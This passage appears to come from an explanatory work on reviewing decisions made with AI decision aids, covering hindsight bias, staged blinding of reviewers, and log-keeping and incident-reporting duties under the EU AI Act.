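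Recording why a reviewer changed a rating helps the hospital tell justified effects of the outcome from bias. "The patient nearly died" is a poor reason to lower a rating. "The later scan showed me a smear on the original that I had overlooked" is better, but it may reflect visual hindsight, since the reviewer now knows where to look. The hospital can test how visible the smear was by adding the original scan to a batch for ten radiologists who know nothing about the case. If nine find the bleed, the doctor missed what most of her colleagues would have seen. If only one does, the reviewer should probably restore her first rating. Ten extra readings of a whole batch are expensive, so a hospital might do this only when the doctor could face serious consequences.

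### Guessing the result

A reviewer may guess the result simply because the case was chosen for review. If the hospital reviews only patients who came back, hiding the later scan achieves little, because reviewers already know that something went wrong. Groebe's Nashville experiment suggests that imagining a bad result can affect a verdict much as hearing about it does.

Mixing in cases that ended well makes it harder for a reviewer to guess how each case ended, but it adds work. In the earlier example, 240 of 10,000 decisions ended badly, and one reviewer would need 80 hours to read those 240 at 20 minutes each. Adding an equal number that ended well doubles this to 160 hours, and a reviewer who knows the mix will still think each case has a 50% chance of having ended badly. Adding four cases that ended well for each one that ended badly reduces that chance to 20%, but takes 400 hours in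 total. To match the real rate of 2.4%, she would have to read all 10,000. The extra reading can also turn up some of the errors that ended well.

The hospital can check how well the blinding works by asking reviewers to guess each result after they have rated the decision. If half of 40 cases ended badly, a reviewer guessing at random would get 27 or more right only about 2% of the time. A high score doesn't prove that the file contained a clue to the result, since a good reviewer may have spotted the bleed or recognised a careless decision, so the hospital should also ask reviewers what they based their guesses on.

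Forensic scientists use a similar procedure called sequential unmasking, which the cognitive neuroscientist Itiel Dror helped to develop. A fingerprint examiner records the features of the mark from the crime scene before she sees the suspect's print. Otherwise she might think she sees features of the clear print in a smudged mark. She can revise her notes after the comparison, but she has to record the changes. She never needs to see information that has no bearing on her task, which may include a suspect's confession. A hospital reviewer, however, does eventually need to see the result, because the hospital also wants to learn from it.

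In *A Forensic Science-Based Model for Identifying and Mitigating Forensic Mental Health Expert Biases*, DiCiro and Sreenivasan apply Dror's wider work on bias to psychologists and psychiatrists who advise courts. One of the fallacies Dror identified is the belief that bias affects only unethical or incompetent experts. If a hospital introduces blind review, some of its senior doctors will probably hold that belief and may take the procedure as an insult.

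### When the system's advice gives the answer away

A reviewer needs to see the tool's output to judge whether the doctor was right to follow or override it, because the doctor had that output when deciding. But the output also gives the reviewer a clue to the result. In the British audit, more than half of the scans the tool flagged showed a bleed, so a reviewer who sees a flag already has a good idea of how the case may have ended. If the tool also marks the suspicious area, she knows where to look.

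The hospital can avoid this by revealing the file in stages. The reviewer first gets the images and the patient's history, and writes her own report. She then sees the tool's output, its error rates and the doctor's decision, and rates how the doctor handled the advice. She learns the result last. Her own report helps show whether a competent reader could find the bleed unaided, which is a separate question from whether it was sensible to follow or override the tool.

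Withholding the tool's output at first is most useful when the panel wants to know what the doctor should have seen for herself. It also reproduces the doctor's position if she read the scan before seeing the output, as in the double reading that Bernstein's team tested. If she saw the output first, an unaided reviewer has an easier or harder task than she did. For example, a clear result may have made her less watchful. In that case, the fairest comparison is with reviewers who also saw the output first. The hospital could give the case to some reviewers in each order, but it would need more reviewers.

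There is little point in withholding the output if the reviewer is only checking whether the doctor followed a rule, such as asking a colleague to look at every flagged scan she wants to clear. The reviewer then needs to know from the start that the scan was flagged.

A reviewer who sees that an automated system refused a loan may look for reasons to justify the refusal. She should first decide the application from the inputs alone and then compare her answer with the system's. If they differ, either could be wrong. Having several reviewers decide independently would show whether the case was clear or whether reasonable people disagree about it.

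### What the log must hold

A hospital can freeze only what somebody recorded. For a blind review in stages, the log needs more than the system's final answer:

| What the log should hold | What the reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|
| The input as the system received it, without the system's markings | Judge the case afresh |
| The software version, settings and thresholds | Rerun the system as it was, if the developer has kept that version |
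| The output as displayed, with any warnings or error rates | See what the person saw, which may have been "clear" and not a score of 3% |
| The times at which the person opened the case, saw the output and decided | Tell whether she could have formed an opinion before seeing the advice |
| The decision and the reasons given at the time | Judge how she handled the advice, without relying on later memories |

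The operator has to keep the same records for cases that end well, to have some to mix in with the cases that end badly. That means storing and protecting a great deal of personal data about people whose cases nobody will review.

The EU's AI Act requires less. Under Article 12, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These include many systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing, and some that are part of regulated products. The log must cover events that help identify risks and monitor how the system works, but Article 12 does not generally require storing every input or the user's reasons.

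Article 12 is more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Their logs must record at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result. This minimum doesn't include faces the system failed to match, so a reviewer could investigate a wrongful match but might find no record of a missed one.

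Providers of high-risk systems and the organisations that use them must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. Six months may be enough for a head scan, because a missed bleed is often discovered within days, but a missed lung tumour may be discovered only after the operator has lawfully deleted the log.

Article 73 of the Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A provider must report once it establishes that its system caused the incident, or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and generally no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.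 For AI tools that are medical devices, the article covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and injuries to patients fall under the separate rules for such devices.

These reports will mostly concern decisions that ended badly, so they can't show how often a system made the same mistake without harming anyone. The provider also already knows the outcome when it judges whether its system was a likely cause. The Act does help later reviewers by requiring the provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect an evaluation of the causes. Before making any such change, a provider could also copy the case file for blind review, and it could send its report on time without waiting for the reviewers' ratings.

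The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for systems used in the areas the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it is unlikely to have much effect before those dates. In the meantime, a hospital that wants logs good enough for blind review will have to ask for them in its contract with the tool's supplier.
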